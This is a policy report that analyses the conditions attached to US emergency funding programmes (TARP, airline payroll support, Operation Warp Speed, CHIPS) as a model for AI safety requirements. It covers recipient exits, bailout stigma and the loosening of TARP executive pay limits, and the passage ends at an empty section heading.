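# Conditions on emergency public funding as a model for AI safety requirements

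## What emergency funding conditions are and how to tell whether they worked

An emergency funding condition is a duty that a company accepts in return for government help in a crisis. The help may be cash, credit, an order for goods or the use of something the government owns. The company might promise to keep its staff, stop paying dividends, prove that a vaccine works or hand over some of its shares. The funder is the public body that gives the help and sets its terms, and the recipient is the company or institution that takes it.

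Between 2008 and 2022 the United States set up four large programmes of this kind: one for banks and carmakers, one for airlines, one for vaccine makers and one for chip manufacturers. Governments can now make the same bargain with AI companies and laboratories, which they supply with land, credit, orders and public compute (computing capacity that a government owns, pays for or allocates). A funder can use the agreement to require a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models) to test its systems, secure them or report accidents. The earlier programmes are the closest thing to a trial of whether recipients keep to such safety requirements.

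### Why governments pay and why they attach terms

A company that runs out of money usually borrows, sells assets or goes through bankruptcy. Governments tend to step in when those options seem unavailable to a whole industry at once, or when one firm's failure would bring down others. In April 2020, US airlines carried 96 percent fewer passengers than a year before, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Treasury's Assistance to the Airline Industry and National Security Businesses* (2026). The study lists the aims of pandemic aid as easing access to credit, saving jobs and keeping a flood of cases out of the bankruptcy courts. In 2008, officials rescued the insurer AIG after concluding that its disorderly collapse would do catastrophic damage to the financial system, according to *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

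Vaccine makers needed speed rather than rescue. A vaccine usually takes ten years or more to develop, and waiting until testing ends to build up production adds to the delay. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) describes the government's spending as "at-risk" because it paid to develop or manufacture candidates that might prove unsafe or ineffective. The chip subsidies responded to a slower emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) notes that the American share of world chip-making capacity fell from around 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2022. Import problems during the pandemic then made the country's dependence on foreign chips hard to ignore. The chip programme is the least like a bailout of the four, and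 its terms have to last the longest.

The main reason to attach conditions is that the funder and the company want different things. Congress wanted airlines to keep workers on the payroll, while an airline with empty planes would otherwise want fewer of them. Bulfone, Ergen and Maggor (2025), in *Regulating via Conditionality*, describe the arrangement as reciprocity, with public support as the carrot and enforceable, checkable conditions as the stick. They consider support with weak or no conditions to be corporate welfare.

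Funders also attach conditions to limit moral hazard. Companies that expect another rescue, and the investors who lend to them, have less reason to be careful, so a funder may want the rescue to impose some loss. CBO's example is the warrant, a right to buy a company's shares later at a price fixed now. If the share price recovers, the government gains and existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company. Public anger is another reason for conditions. Congress set up the Congressional Oversight Panel to monitor the 2008 rescue. The panel's *Executive Compensation Restrictions in the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2011) attributed the limits on executive pay partly to taxpayers' need to recover their investment and partly to frustration that public money was going to executives of bailed-out firms.

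Strict terms can discourage companies from taking the funding, though. Congress authorised up to $46 billion of pandemic loans to airlines and companies important to national security, but the Treasury lent less than $3 billion. CBO attributes the low demand to the strict terms and, for the airlines, to the grants they could get instead. How much a funder can ask depends on its leverage, meaning how much worse off the recipient would be without the support.

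### The four programmes

Under the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the Treasury rescued AIG, General Motors and Chrysler, helped homeowners, and ran the Capital Purchase Program, which put money into 707 banks and other financial institutions. The bank scheme was formally voluntary, but ProPublica's *Capital Purchase Program* reports that a number of bank chiefs said regulators had strongly urged them to join. According to *Exiting TARP* (2011), an audit by TARP's special inspector general (SIGTARP), the bank scheme's original terms barred most recipients from repaying for three years. Congress lifted the bar in February 2009.

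The size of such programmes is hard to state because the amounts that Congress authorises, an agency commits and companies receive can differ widely. GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) reports that Operation Warp Speed, the vaccine effort of the defence and health departments, had committed at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021. A later Reuters story in Rappler gave a figure of more than $30 billion. The gap is wider for the CHIPS and Science Act. By April 2026, the Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion of the $39 billion that Congress had set aside for factories, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026).

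| Programme | Date | Size | Recipients | Chief conditions | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubled Asset Relief Program, including the Capital Purchase Program for banks | October 2008 | $700bn authorised; $443.5bn paid out, $204.9bn of it through the bank scheme | 707 banks and other institutions; AIG; carmakers; homeowners | Preferred shares and warrants for the Treasury; limits on executive pay; at first, no early repayment | GAO, SIGTARP, Congressional Oversight Panel |
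| CARES Act payroll support for airlines | March 2020, with two extensions | $63bn provided; $59bn paid out | Over 600 airlines and contractors in the first round | No layoffs, furloughs or wage cuts before set dates; no dividends or buybacks; limits on executive pay; continued service where the government thought it necessary; notes and warrants from larger recipients | CBO |
| Operation Warp Speed | May 2020 | At least $20bn committed by March 2021 | Mostly six vaccine companies | Payment on authorisation and delivery, or in steps for milestones; rights to terminate; access to plants | GAO |
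| CHIPS and Science Act | August 2022 | $39bn for factory incentives, plus a tax credit | 24 companies with 49 projects by July 2026 | Proof of each milestone before payment; a final deadline backed by recovery of funds; since August 2025, shares for the government in some awards | GAO, Congressional Research Service |

### The forms that support takes

- A grant is money that the recipient does not repay. Most of the airline payroll support took this form.
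- A loan is money that the recipient repays with interest. Passenger airlines that got more than $100 million in payroll support also owed the Treasury ten-year notes, which CBO likens to loans, for 30 percent of everything above that line.
- A loan guarantee is the government's promise to repay a private lender if the borrower does not.
- A share purchase makes the government a part-owner. The Treasury mostly bought preferred stock from the banks, which by SIGTARP's definition usually pays a fixed dividend ahead of ordinary shareholders and typically carries no vote.
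- An advance purchase is an order for a product that is not yet ready, at an agreed price. Pfizer's first agreement, in GAO's account, covered 100 million doses at $19.50 each.
- A tax credit cuts a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends. The credit for chip factories and equipment began at 25 percent, and Congress raised it to 35 percent in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.
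- A lease lets the recipient use land or compute that the government keeps.

The form of support largely determines how long the funder keeps leverage over the recipient. Once a grant is fully paid, the funder has little leverage except clawback, the right to recover the money if the recipient breaches a condition. A loan or shareholding gives the funder leverage until repayment or sale, but a recipient that dislikes its duties may look for an exit, ending them by repaying or giving up the support. With a lease or payment in instalments, the funder can withhold something at every stage. A tax credit leaves the least room for bargaining, since any company that meets the statute's terms can claim it.

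Bulfone and colleagues make a related distinction between conditions a company must meet to get support and conditions it must keep meeting afterwards. The second kind depends on monitoring and on the state's ability to withdraw support from a company that underperforms.

### Five kinds of condition

Conditions also sort by what the recipient has to do, and so by what an inspector would have to look at.

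Payout limits restrict dividends, share buybacks and executive pay, which move money from the company to its owners and managers. The airlines accepted limits on all three. The Congressional Oversight Panel explains that Congress limited bonuses and other incentive pay at TARP recipients to one-third of total pay. An accountant can check such a limit from the company's books if the agreement defines pay clearly.

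Duties to act govern how the company runs its business, such as by requiring it to keep staff, serve remote towns, lend or build a factory. A few prohibitions also belong in this category. For example, chip companies that take CHIPS money accept a limit on any "material expansion" of their manufacturing capacity in countries of concern, a condition that Pamilih singles out in a post for the Harvard Kennedy School.

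Some conditions require proof of a result before payment, such as a milestone payment, which is made only when the recipient has shown a specified result. The government agreed to pay Pfizer only after the Food and Drug Administration had authorised or licensed the vaccine, and then as doses arrived. According to GAO, Moderna's production contract provided for payments along the way without an authorisation.

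Control rights give the funder a say in the company's decisions or a way to step in. Common forms include voting shares, board seats and vetoes. The vaccine agreements contain a less common form. If a company could not supply enough doses and made a business decision to stop production, or went bankrupt, it would have to license its formula and know-how so that another manufacturer could supply the government.

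Reporting conditions include accounts, progress reports, audits and access for officials. The weakest form is self-certification, in which the recipient signs a statement that it has complied. Five of the six vaccine companies went much further and let officials into their plants. Reporting seldom achieves much alone, but without it a funder cannot judge the rest of the agreement.

Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023), in *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, sort areas of company behaviour by public aim instead: affordable access to the product, steering firms toward social goals, sharing profits, and reinvesting them. This suits a government still deciding what it wants, but is less useful for checking whether a company complied with a particular clause. They also define "conditionality" more narrowly, so that it covers a demand that a subsidised exporter train its workers but not an export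 subsidy that only produces exports. Paying for a working vaccine may not qualify under that definition. A wider definition, in which any duty accepted in return for support is a condition, seems better here, since a funder can pay for proof of safety in much the same way as it pays for proof that a vaccine works.

### Four tests of a condition

People who argue over whether a condition "worked" are often answering different questions. They may be asking whether the condition entered the contract, whether the recipient obeyed it, whether it changed behaviour beyond what would have happened anyway, or whether it lasted as long as its purpose needed. A condition can pass some of these tests and fail others.

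The contract test needs care because a government's announced aims do not by themselves oblige recipients to do anything. According to SIGTARP, the Treasury wanted its bank investments to let lenders meet the nation's credit needs, but the test is whether a clause obliged a bank to lend. The answer can also vary by recipient. Five of the six vaccine companies accepted the fallback licence, but Pfizer did not. Defence officials told GAO that they could not get it from Pfizer because the government had played no part in developing its vaccine.

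Checking whether a recipient met a condition requires a measure, a date and preferably someone other than the recipient to do the checking. The answer can depend heavily on which date is used. The chip agreements, as GAO describes them, have three. A company faces no penalty for missing the anticipated completion date. If it misses the due date for a milestone, it loses the payment tied to that milestone. If it misses the clawback date for the whole project, the government may demand back what it has already paid. A project can therefore run later than the company forecast and still be fully compliant. A waiver, the funder's decision to excuse a recipient from a condition or relax it, makes compliance harder to judge, because the company can then comply by doing less than the original condition required.

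Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the condition. Mazzucato and Rodrik make it the narrower of their two measures of success and do not try to assess it for their own cases. It is hard to assess because nobody can observe what would have happened without the condition, and there are two such scenarios to consider.

A hypothetical airline has 10,000 staff. Without public money, it would shrink to 7,000. With unconditional money, it would shrink to 8,500. With money and a ban on layoffs, it would still shrink to 9,500, because some staff would accept voluntary buyouts (which the real airline agreements allowed). The money and the ban together save 9,500 − 7,000 = 2,500 jobs, but the ban accounts for only 9,500 − 8,500 = 1,000 of them, and the money accounts for the other 1,500. An evaluator who compares conditional support with no support at all will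 attribute all 2,500 to the ban.

Fungibility makes it even harder to tell whether a condition worked, because public money frees the recipient's other money and nobody can trace spending to one source. *COVID Money Tracker*, from the US budget-watchdog group CRFB, records that airlines had to use their payroll support exclusively for wages, salaries and benefits. But a dollar that covers a wage the airline would have paid anyway releases a dollar for something else, so receipts showing that the grant went on wages don't show whether the airline spent more on wages than it otherwise would have. Recipients can also distort the baseline by acting before the funding is approved. The Congressional Research Service cites economists who found that chip companies were hiring from June 2021 in expectation of subsidies, more than a year before the CHIPS Act became law. A before-and-after comparison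 that starts when the law was signed would miss those hires.

A funder's profit or loss does not show whether a condition worked either. CBO (2024) put the final result of TARP's bank scheme at a gain of $16 billion and that of the carmakers' rescue at a cost of $12 billion. Those figures measure what the support cost the public, not whether a clause changed how any bank or carmaker behaved. Mazzucato and Rodrik's broader measure, whether the public value was worth the investment, applies to the programme as a whole, and a programme that was not worth the investment can still contain a sound condition.

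The right duration for a condition depends on its purpose. Under the first airline agreements, the ban on layoffs ran to 30 September 2020 and the ban on buybacks and dividends ran a year longer, according to CRFB. Those dates suited only a short slump in travel, and Congress later extended the support twice. A vaccine order ends once the doses arrive. Chip factories take longer. The Congressional Research Service gives expected completion dates as late as October 2033, with two presidential elections before then. GAO found that the Commerce Department amended its agreements with 14 of the companies between January 2025 and April 2026.

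## Judging how much the recipient needs the money

A company can avoid funding conditions by refusing the money, and can often end them by repaying early. A funder therefore needs terms that the company will both accept and stay under. The company will accept if the support's advantage over its best alternative outweighs the burden of the conditions. It will stay only while the value of the remaining support outweighs the remaining burden. A company that accepts the terms during a crisis may leave within months, because its alternatives usually improve as the crisis eases.

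Suppose a company needs $1 billion for three years. Private lenders want 12 percent interest and the government asks 5 percent, so the public loan saves the company $70 million a year. Meeting the loan's conditions costs $40 million a year. The company signs, as it would for any cost below $70 million. A year later markets have calmed and private lenders offer 8 percent. The public loan now saves only $30 million a year, so the company would gain $10 million a year by repaying it, or $20 million over the two years left. It will repay early unless doing so costs more than $20 million.

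These sums wrongly treat the company as a single decision-maker. A limit on the chief executive's pay is a small cost to a large bank but a large one to the chief executive, who has a big say in whether to sign or repay.

### How the largest banks left TARP

The original contracts for TARP's bank scheme allowed one exception to the three-year bar on repayment. *Throwing Off the TARP* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2009), by lawyers at the firm Cravath, explains that a bank could repay early with its regulator's consent, but only with cash from selling new preferred or common stock. SIGTARP adds that the sale had to raise at least a quarter of what the Treasury had invested. So a bank could leave the scheme once private investors had replaced a good part of the government's money, which seems a sensible condition for a bank that had just needed a rescue.

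In the stimulus law of 17 February 2009, Congress removed the limits on how soon banks could repay the government and where they could get the money. It required the Treasury to accept repayment after consulting the bank's regulator. Neither the Treasury nor the regulators had criteria ready for deciding which banks should leave the program.

According to the Cravath lawyers, repaying would end the pay limits, reduce government influence over management and give the bank a chance to buy back the government's warrants cheaply. The board had to weigh these gains against the cost of raising new capital and the risk of needing more later. This comparison is the stay test in practice, and the answer for the strongest banks was already clear by spring.

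The regulators still had some leverage, but it came mostly from their ordinary powers over banks rather than from the funding agreements. In early 2009 they had tested whether the 19 largest institutions could absorb the losses of a deep recession. On 1 June the Federal Reserve announced that a tested bank could repay only if it met the capital targets from the test, could borrow long-term without a government guarantee and had sold new common stock. Regulators wanted common stock because its owners take the first losses, whereas preferred stock, which the Treasury held, behaves more like debt. A funder without such powers over the recipient would have had little leverage after February.

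Nine of the banks left on 17 June. According to SIGTARP, they repaid $66.7 billion and issued $28.8 billion of common stock in connection with their exits, about 43 cents for each dollar repaid. The ratio varied a lot among the banks. American Express issued $0.5 billion against a repayment of $3.4 billion, while State Street issued more than it repaid.

Eight tested banks remained in the scheme, and the regulators thought them weaker. On 3 November the Federal Reserve sent them new, unpublished guidance. A bank could wait for supervisors to finish reviewing its long-term capital plan, or leave sooner by issuing at least $1 of new common stock for every $2 it repaid.

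### Bank of America's exit

Bank of America owed $45 billion, including $20 billion from a second TARP programme that had supported the bank during its purchase of Merrill Lynch. The faster route therefore required half of the $45 billion, or $22.5 billion, in new common stock. The bank submitted 11 proposals in four weeks, none of which reached that figure. The table shows some of them, with amounts from SIGTARP's audit.

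| Date in 2009 | Step | New common stock | Share of $22.5bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November | First proposal | $9.25bn | 41% |
| 12 November | Second proposal | $12.7bn | 56% |
| 17 November | Sixth proposal | $14.0bn | 62% |
| 23 November | Ninth proposal | $15.0bn | 67% |
| 1 December | Eleventh proposal, approved the next day | $18.8bn | 84% |
| 4 December | Actual sale | $19.3bn | 86% |

The bank ended up $3.2 billion short. Regulators let it make up the difference with $1.7 billion of stock that employees would receive in place of cash bonuses, plus a promise to raise $3 billion by selling assets in 2010. Sheila Bair, who chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), called such substitutes "gimmicks", partly because they did not require outside investors to judge that the bank was sound.

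The regulators gave way within a month of writing the rule mostly because they feared a failed sale. An issue of $22.5 billion would have been the largest sale of common stock in American history, and officials at the Treasury and two of the regulators thought that a visible failure could destabilise the bank and shake confidence in the others. The guidance allowed a gradual exit through partial repayment, but Bank of America insisted on leaving completely and at once. It cited the pay restrictions, its search for a new chief executive and what investors would think of a bank still in the programme. The Treasury also wanted the government out of bank ownership. Its assistant secretary, Herb Allison, recalled the message to the banks as "we want the money back as soon as you can do this".

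Bair replied that a bank that couldn't raise the required stock was too weak to leave. She later told SIGTARP that investors had asked for more shares than the bank offered and that it "could've gotten the whole thing". That is decent evidence that a larger offering wouldn't have failed, although strong demand for $19.3 billion of stock doesn't show what price another $3.2 billion would have fetched. Her better point is that the regulators took the exit date as fixed and asked how much stock the market could absorb that week, when they could have kept the amount fixed and made the bank wait. SIGTARP called this "arguably" a missed opportunity. John Walsh, the acting head of another regulator, defended the flexibility as "pragmatic and necessary" in the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators bent TARP rules*, and said it had caused the banks no financial problems.

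The concession also weakened the rule for the next bank. Eight days after the Federal Reserve approved Bank of America's plan, Wells Fargo cited it as a reason to accept capital other than new common stock. Of the four large banks that left the program that winter, only Citigroup met the one-for-two minimum.

The largest banks still left TARP better capitalised than they had been before it, measured by common stock. Bank of America issued more than twice the common stock it had first proposed, and SIGTARP concluded that the argument among regulators had increased both the amount and the quality of the capital that banks had to raise. Wider measures of capital, which include preferred stock, fell at first because the banks did not fully replace the Treasury's money.

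The regulators got this much because the banks were so keen to leave. By late 2009 Bank of America wanted to escape the pay limits and the label of a bailed-out bank more than it wanted cheap public capital, and it was prepared to dilute its shareholders to do so. A funder can therefore trade away a condition that recipients dislike in exchange for something else. This only helps if the funder cares more about what it gets in return than about the condition, as the regulators did with capital.

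### Which banks left early

*Escaping TARP* (Wilson and Wu, 2012) examined which banks left the program early, in 2009. Larger publicly traded banks left sooner, as did those with better accounting results, stronger capital ratios and fewer troubled loans. Banks that raised private capital that year were significantly more likely to repay early. The stay test roughly predicts this pattern, since these banks had the best alternatives to public money. But the regulators' exit rules would produce the same pattern on their own, because a large bank could not leave without adequate capital and a stock sale.

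The published abstract also reports that banks with highly paid chief executives in 2008 were significantly more likely to leave early. But in an earlier abstract, on Wilson's web page *Research on Bank Bailouts*, the link appeared only when the researchers compared pay at the two groups of banks directly. It was not statistically significant in regressions that accounted for several characteristics at once.

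The difference matters because big banks pay their chief executives more and also find it easier to raise capital. A direct comparison would show higher pay among the early leavers even if no executive had considered the pay limits. Regression can adjust for size and capital, but only for what the researchers measured, and a result that changes between drafts probably depends a good deal on how they set up the analysis. A correlation of this kind can show which banks a funder is likely to lose first, but not how many would have stayed without the pay limits. The bankers' statements to regulators are better evidence that the limits mattered, although Bank of America's executives called the limits one factor among many.

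There is similar evidence on the decision to sign. Cadman, Carter and Lynch studied 263 publicly traded banks that the government had approved for TARP money, as reported in Hayward (2012). Thirty-five of the banks, or 13 percent, turned the money down, and the study concluded that the pay provisions had discouraged some banks from taking part. Most banks still accepted the terms, at a time when private capital was scarce.

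Leaving early may also have let banks keep much of the benefit of the rescue. Berger and Roman (2013) found that TARP recipients gained market share and market power relative to other banks, and that the gains came mainly or entirely from those that repaid early. One possible explanation is that customers still saw these banks as safe after repayment had freed them from the programme's costs. The banks that repaid early were stronger to begin with, so they might have made some of these gains without TARP.

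### Bailout stigma

A company may also refuse help, or hurry to give it back, to avoid looking weak. If investors think that only weak companies need a rescue, accepting one makes private funding more expensive. Economists call this bailout stigma. *Bailout Stigma* (Che, Choe and Rhee, 2020) presents a two-period model of it.

Each firm in the model owns assets whose value, θ, only the firm knows. In the simplest version θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In each period the firm can sell one unit to pay for a project that earns a net return S. Buyers can't tell good assets from bad, so they pay the average value of what is on sale. If every firm with assets worth up to some cutoff c sells, that average is c/2. A firm exactly at the cutoff is indifferent between selling and holding, so the price plus the project's return must equal the value it gives up:

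c/2 + S = c, and so c = 2S.

With S = 1/4, firms with assets worth up to 1/2 sell them at a price of 1/4. The other half of firms, whose assets are worth more, keep them and forgo good projects. The rescue is meant to correct this market failure.

The government now offers to buy assets at a higher price, in the first period only, and everyone can see who accepts. In one possible outcome, many strong firms take the offer and then stay out of the market in the second period, because buyers assume that a rescued firm still looking for money must have bad assets. Private trade is then lower than it would have been without a rescue. In the other, strong firms refuse the offer to show that they don't need it, and buyers later pay them better prices. With the numbers above, the first outcome becomes impossible once the government pays more than about 0.6, because so many weak firms accept a generous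 offer that refusing it becomes a believable sign of strength.

The offer in this model has no conditions, yet strong firms still turn it down. A funder that meets refusals therefore shouldn't assume that its terms are too strict, and softening them may not bring those companies in. Che and colleagues admit that direct evidence for either outcome is hard to find, but they give some suggestive cases. Ford refused TARP loans in 2008 to present itself as the healthiest of the Detroit carmakers. Jamie Dimon, who ran JPMorgan Chase, was eager to repay what he called "Scarlet Letter" money.

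Secrecy would remove the stigma in the model, but it is hard to maintain and conflicts with public reporting. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson tried another remedy in October 2008 by pressing the nine largest banks to join together, so that taking the money would reveal nothing about any one of them. The effect wore off, and by early 2009 some recipients were complaining of stigma. Each departure made it more awkward for the rest to stay. Wells Fargo had planned to repay in four instalments through most of 2010, but it repaid everything at once two weeks after Bank of America did. PNC, a smaller bank, moved its planned repayment from the second quarter of 2010 to the first within days of Wells Fargo's and Citigroup's announcements. A funder with several recipients should expect them to watch one another, and several may leave at around the same time.

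### Boeing's refusal in 2020

A company that can raise money elsewhere can turn down public funding and its conditions, as Boeing did in 2020. The CARES Act's pandemic loans included $17 billion for businesses important to national security, according to Janes, and observers saw Boeing as a likely borrower. Its jets were not selling, and the grounding of the 737 Max had hurt it before the pandemic began. On 30 April it sold $25 billion of bonds, repayable over three to 40 years, and announced that it would not seek government aid "at this time". AIN's *Boeing Passes on CARES Act Funding With $25B Bond* (2020) notes that the sale let the company avoid giving the government shares in return for loans, an exchange its chief executive, David Calhoun, had repeatedly opposed.

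A rating agency had just cut Boeing's credit to one step above junk. To raise the private money, the company promised bondholders a higher interest rate for each downgrade below investment grade, according to The National. Boeing preferred this to having the government as a shareholder. It had an alternative that Bank of America lacked in October 2008, and the Treasury's terms failed the sign test.

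The government was partly responsible for that alternative. Defense Mirror's *Boeing to Raise $25 Billion in Bonds, Refuse US Government Aid* quotes a statement in which the company attributed the strong demand for its bonds partly to market confidence created by the CARES Act and federal support programmes. Boeing was also using some of the Act's tax relief, according to Air Cargo Next. It therefore benefited from public support that did not require a loan agreement, and declined the support that might have required it to give up shares. If the aim was to keep Boeing in business, the policy succeeded at little cost to the taxpayer. But the company was also planning to cut its workforce, and without a loan the Treasury had no loan conditions it could use to object.

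### What to check before drafting

A funder should start with what the company could get elsewhere, at what price and how soon. This includes other public help, such as the airlines' grants or the market support behind Boeing's bonds. If a frontier developer wants public compute, the funder should compare its offer with the computing capacity that the developer's investors would pay for. If that capacity is nearly as good, the funder can ask for little in return, however large the grant.

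The estimate also needs a date, because the funder's leverage can fall quickly. The June exits came eight months after the first TARP payments to the largest banks. A funder should try to settle the exit terms along with the entry terms, while the company still needs the money. In TARP, regulators wrote their exit rules after Congress had allowed early exits, then renegotiated them with banks that were already leaving. A legislature that wants its money back can also remove a lock-in clause, as Congress did.

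A duty can survive repayment if the agreement provides for it and someone with authority over the company is still checking. Repayment freed the TARP banks from the pay limits, but a few other promises lasted longer. PNC had to raise capital or sell assets if its capital ratios fell below set minimums before 30 June 2011, more than a year after it repaid. Bank of America's promise to sell assets also lasted beyond its exit. The Federal Reserve waived an interim deadline in June 2010 after the bank realised it would miss it, but the bank met the final deadline that November.

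Duties that last longer make the sign test harder to pass. The company in the earlier example saves $70 million in the first year and $30 million in each of the next two, or $130 million in all. If repayment ends its duties, it will accept conditions costing almost $70 million a year, then repay after the first year. If the duties run for three years whether or not it repays, and it foresees the fall in private interest rates, it will accept no more than about $43 million a year ($130 million ÷ 3).

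## Limiting executive pay, dividends and share buybacks

Payout limits are easy to check from a company's books, but TARP's pay limits still weakened within two years at the companies that stayed in the programme longest. The pandemic programmes used cruder limits, which were harder to loosen. The main difference is that TARP let an official grant exceptions, and that official was under constant pressure to grant them.

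### How TARP limited pay

The law that created TARP in October 2008 restricted the form of executive pay more than the amount. The Treasury's first rules limited pay that rewarded excessive risk, banned large severance payments and required executives to return bonuses in some circumstances. Companies also lost the tax deduction on any part of a senior executive's salary above $500,000. The first nine recipients still paid about $32.6 billion in bonuses for 2008, according to a count by New York's attorney general cited in SIGTARP's *The Special Master's Determinations for Executive Compensation of Companies Receiving Exceptional Assistance* (2012).

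On 4 February 2009 President Obama announced a $500,000 cap on pay for top executives at the most heavily supported companies. Anything more would come in stock that they could not cash in until the company had repaid its aid. In the stimulus law of 17 February, Congress instead barred bonuses for each recipient's highest-paid employees, except in restricted stock worth at most a third of their total pay. Restricted stock is stock that an employee can keep or sell only after meeting set terms. The ban covered between one and 25 employees at each company, depending on how much aid it had taken. Neither the law nor the Treasury's later rules contained the $500,000 cap, which remained only as a guideline.

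In June 2009 the Treasury created the office of the Special Master and appointed Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer, to run it. He set individual pay for the top 25 employees at each of seven companies: AIG, Bank of America, Citigroup, General Motors, Chrysler, and the car-finance companies Chrysler Financial and Ally. For the next 75 employees at each company, he approved only the structure of their pay.

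Feinberg first set each executive's total pay, generally at or below the median for similar jobs at similar companies. He then set a cash salary, generally no higher than $500,000 unless the company showed "good cause" for more. Up to a third of the total could be restricted stock. The rest was "stock salary", company shares that the executive owned at once but could sell only in instalments over several years. For Michael Carpenter, who became Ally's chief executive in 2009, Feinberg approved an annual package of $9.5 million, with about $950,000 in cash, $3.1 million in restricted stock and $5.4 million in stock salary. Carpenter could cash in the restricted stock only as Ally repaid the Treasury.

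Total pay for the top 25 fell by an average of 54.8 percent in the first year, from 2008 to 2009, with cuts at individual companies ranging from 24.2 to 85.6 percent, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel. Cash pay fell by more than 90 percent, according to the U.S. Treasury's *The Special Master for TARP Executive Compensation Issues First Rulings*. Most of the drop in cash pay probably came from the statutory ban on cash bonuses, which had been a large part of these executives' pay, rather than from Feinberg's bargaining. A comparison with 2008 also can't show how far pay at the seven failing companies would have fallen without any limits.

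### How the limits loosened

SIGTARP followed its first audit with two more, *Treasury Continues Approving Excessive Pay for Top Executives at Bailed-Out Companies* (2013) and *Treasury Significantly Loosened Executive Pay Limits Resulting in Excessive Pay* (2014). Together they cover five years of decisions. The table uses their counts of employees with cash salaries above the $500,000 guideline.

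| Pay year | Companies under the office | Employees whose pay it set | Cash salary above $500,000 | GM and Ally only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 7 | 137 | 10 (7%) | 5 of 43 (12%) |
| 2010 | 5 | 121 | 22 (18%) | 9 of 49 (18%) |
| 2011 | 4 | 98 | 22 (22%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| 2012 | 3 | 69 | 23 (33%) | – |
| 2013 | 2 | 47 | 16 (34%) | 16 of 47 (34%) |

The overall share rose partly because Bank of America and Citigroup, which received no such exceptions, were no longer under the office's authority after 2009. GM and Ally are a better test because they remained under it throughout. The share of their top employees above the guideline nearly tripled by 2011 and was the same in 2013. The office made most of these concessions early, although SIGTARP's harshest criticism came in 2013 and 2014.

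Other limits continued to loosen after 2011. The average package at GM and Ally rose 28 percent, from $2.4 million in 2009 to $3.0 million in 2013. Restricted stock was typically a third of pay at the two companies in 2009. At Ally it fell to nothing in 2012, returned at 5 percent in 2013 after SIGTARP complained, and disappeared again in 2014. The office also let GM and Ally employees sell their stock salary a year sooner. Restricted stock was the part of pay that most directly rewarded executives for repaying the taxpayer, so its loss may have mattered more than the higher cash salaries.

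The same office kept closer to the statutory limits. The packages it approved through 2014 consisted of cash salary, stock salary and restricted stock, with no new cash bonuses. None of the GM or Ally packages for 2013 had more than a third in restricted stock. But Congress had set only a maximum for restricted stock, so the office could drop it without breaking the law.

### Why exceptions multiplied

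The office never defined "good cause". SIGTARP found that the office wrote down its method only after its first round of decisions in October 2009, and even then gave no meaningful test for an exception. Some companies said they hadn't known they could ask for an exception.

Without a test for exceptions, the office and the companies bargained over how many to allow. In early 2010 the office's staff told GM that it could have at most five employees above $500,000 and four at exactly $500,000, and let GM choose them. The office eventually approved nine above $500,000. Ally's executives said they got a "ballpark number" of two to four exceptions and that the chief executive, Michael Carpenter, picked the names. Carpenter argued that one executive in his or her early forties, with two children in private school, would be "cash poor" on $500,000.

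Exceptions also tended to last once the office granted them. For several AIG and GM employees in 2011, the recorded justification for a high cash salary was "No Change". Patricia Geoghegan, who succeeded Feinberg in September 2010, told SIGTARP that reopening pay each year would be disruptive and that it was relatively easy to keep things as they were. For 2012 she approved all 18 raises that companies requested. One went to an employee of Ally's mortgage subsidiary weeks before the subsidiary filed for bankruptcy. By June 2013 the office's written guideline was only that cash salaries should "in most cases" not exceed $500,000, with no mention of good cause.

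The office's other duties made it hard to refuse companies' requests on pay. The Treasury's rules required the Special Master to restrain pay and avoid rewarding excessive risk, but also to keep the companies competitive so that they could repay. Feinberg called these principles inherently inconsistent and said that Congress and the Treasury had made repayment his top priority. Every company could therefore argue that a pay cut would drive away the people it needed to repay taxpayers. Feinberg recalled hearing that executives might leave for China.

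At AIG, other Treasury officials also pressed the official who set pay limits to allow higher pay, arguing that the disputed amounts were small compared with what AIG owed the government. That argument is reasonable for any one salary, but accepting it for every salary would leave no limit. The government's large investment gave it a reason to avoid upsetting AIG's management, though such a stake might be expected to strengthen its bargaining position.

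### The Treasury's defence

The Treasury rejected much of this criticism. Geoghegan replied to the first audit that her office had cut average cash pay by more than 90 percent while leaving the companies well placed to repay, as reported in Banker & Tradesman's *TARP Pay Czar Pressured On Executive Pay*. Her office added that the $500,000 figure was a discretionary guideline, and that it had required a justification for each exception and made the final decision itself.

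In January 2013 Geoghegan disputed the claim that pay had gone above the median. As DS News reported, she put average total pay for the top 25 at the 48th percentile for AIG, the 50th for GM, and somewhere between the 50th and 75th for Ally. SIGTARP had found that 63 percent of the employees at the three companies were above the median, by a combined $37 million. Both sets of figures can be right, since if three executives are at the 60th percentile and a fourth is at the 12th, three-quarters are above the median but the average is the 48th percentile. The Treasury's defence is fairly good for AIG and GM, since its guideline was only that pay should "generally" stay at or below the median. It is weak for Ally, where the Treasury's own figure is above the guideline.

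The office did sometimes refuse requests. In 2013 it turned down raises for three GM employees and three at Ally, and the Treasury had earlier rejected a request from GM's chief executive to free the company from the limits. People who entered the top 25 still took large cuts. Total pay in 2013 was 46 percent lower than in 2012 for the seven newcomers at Ally and 26 percent lower for the ten at GM. Geoghegan told SIGTARP that almost all the GM employees who received raises that year were below the median. Feinberg defended her in a letter to Congress, arguing that exceptions should become more common as market conditions changed, but SIGTARP answered that a median already moves with the market.

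The Treasury's broadest argument was that it got the money back. Geoghegan told Congress in February 2013 that the government had recovered all $182 billion of its support for AIG, with a return of $22.7 billion, and that her office was working for similar results. SIGTARP pointed to losses of $11.2 billion on GM and $1.8 billion on Ally by April 2014. Neither the AIG return nor these losses show whether the pay limits worked, because the value of the shares depended far more on the insurance and car markets. SIGTARP's objection is about fairness, that executives shouldn't get raises while taxpayers take losses, and it holds whether or not the raises helped the companies.

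### AIG's retention payments

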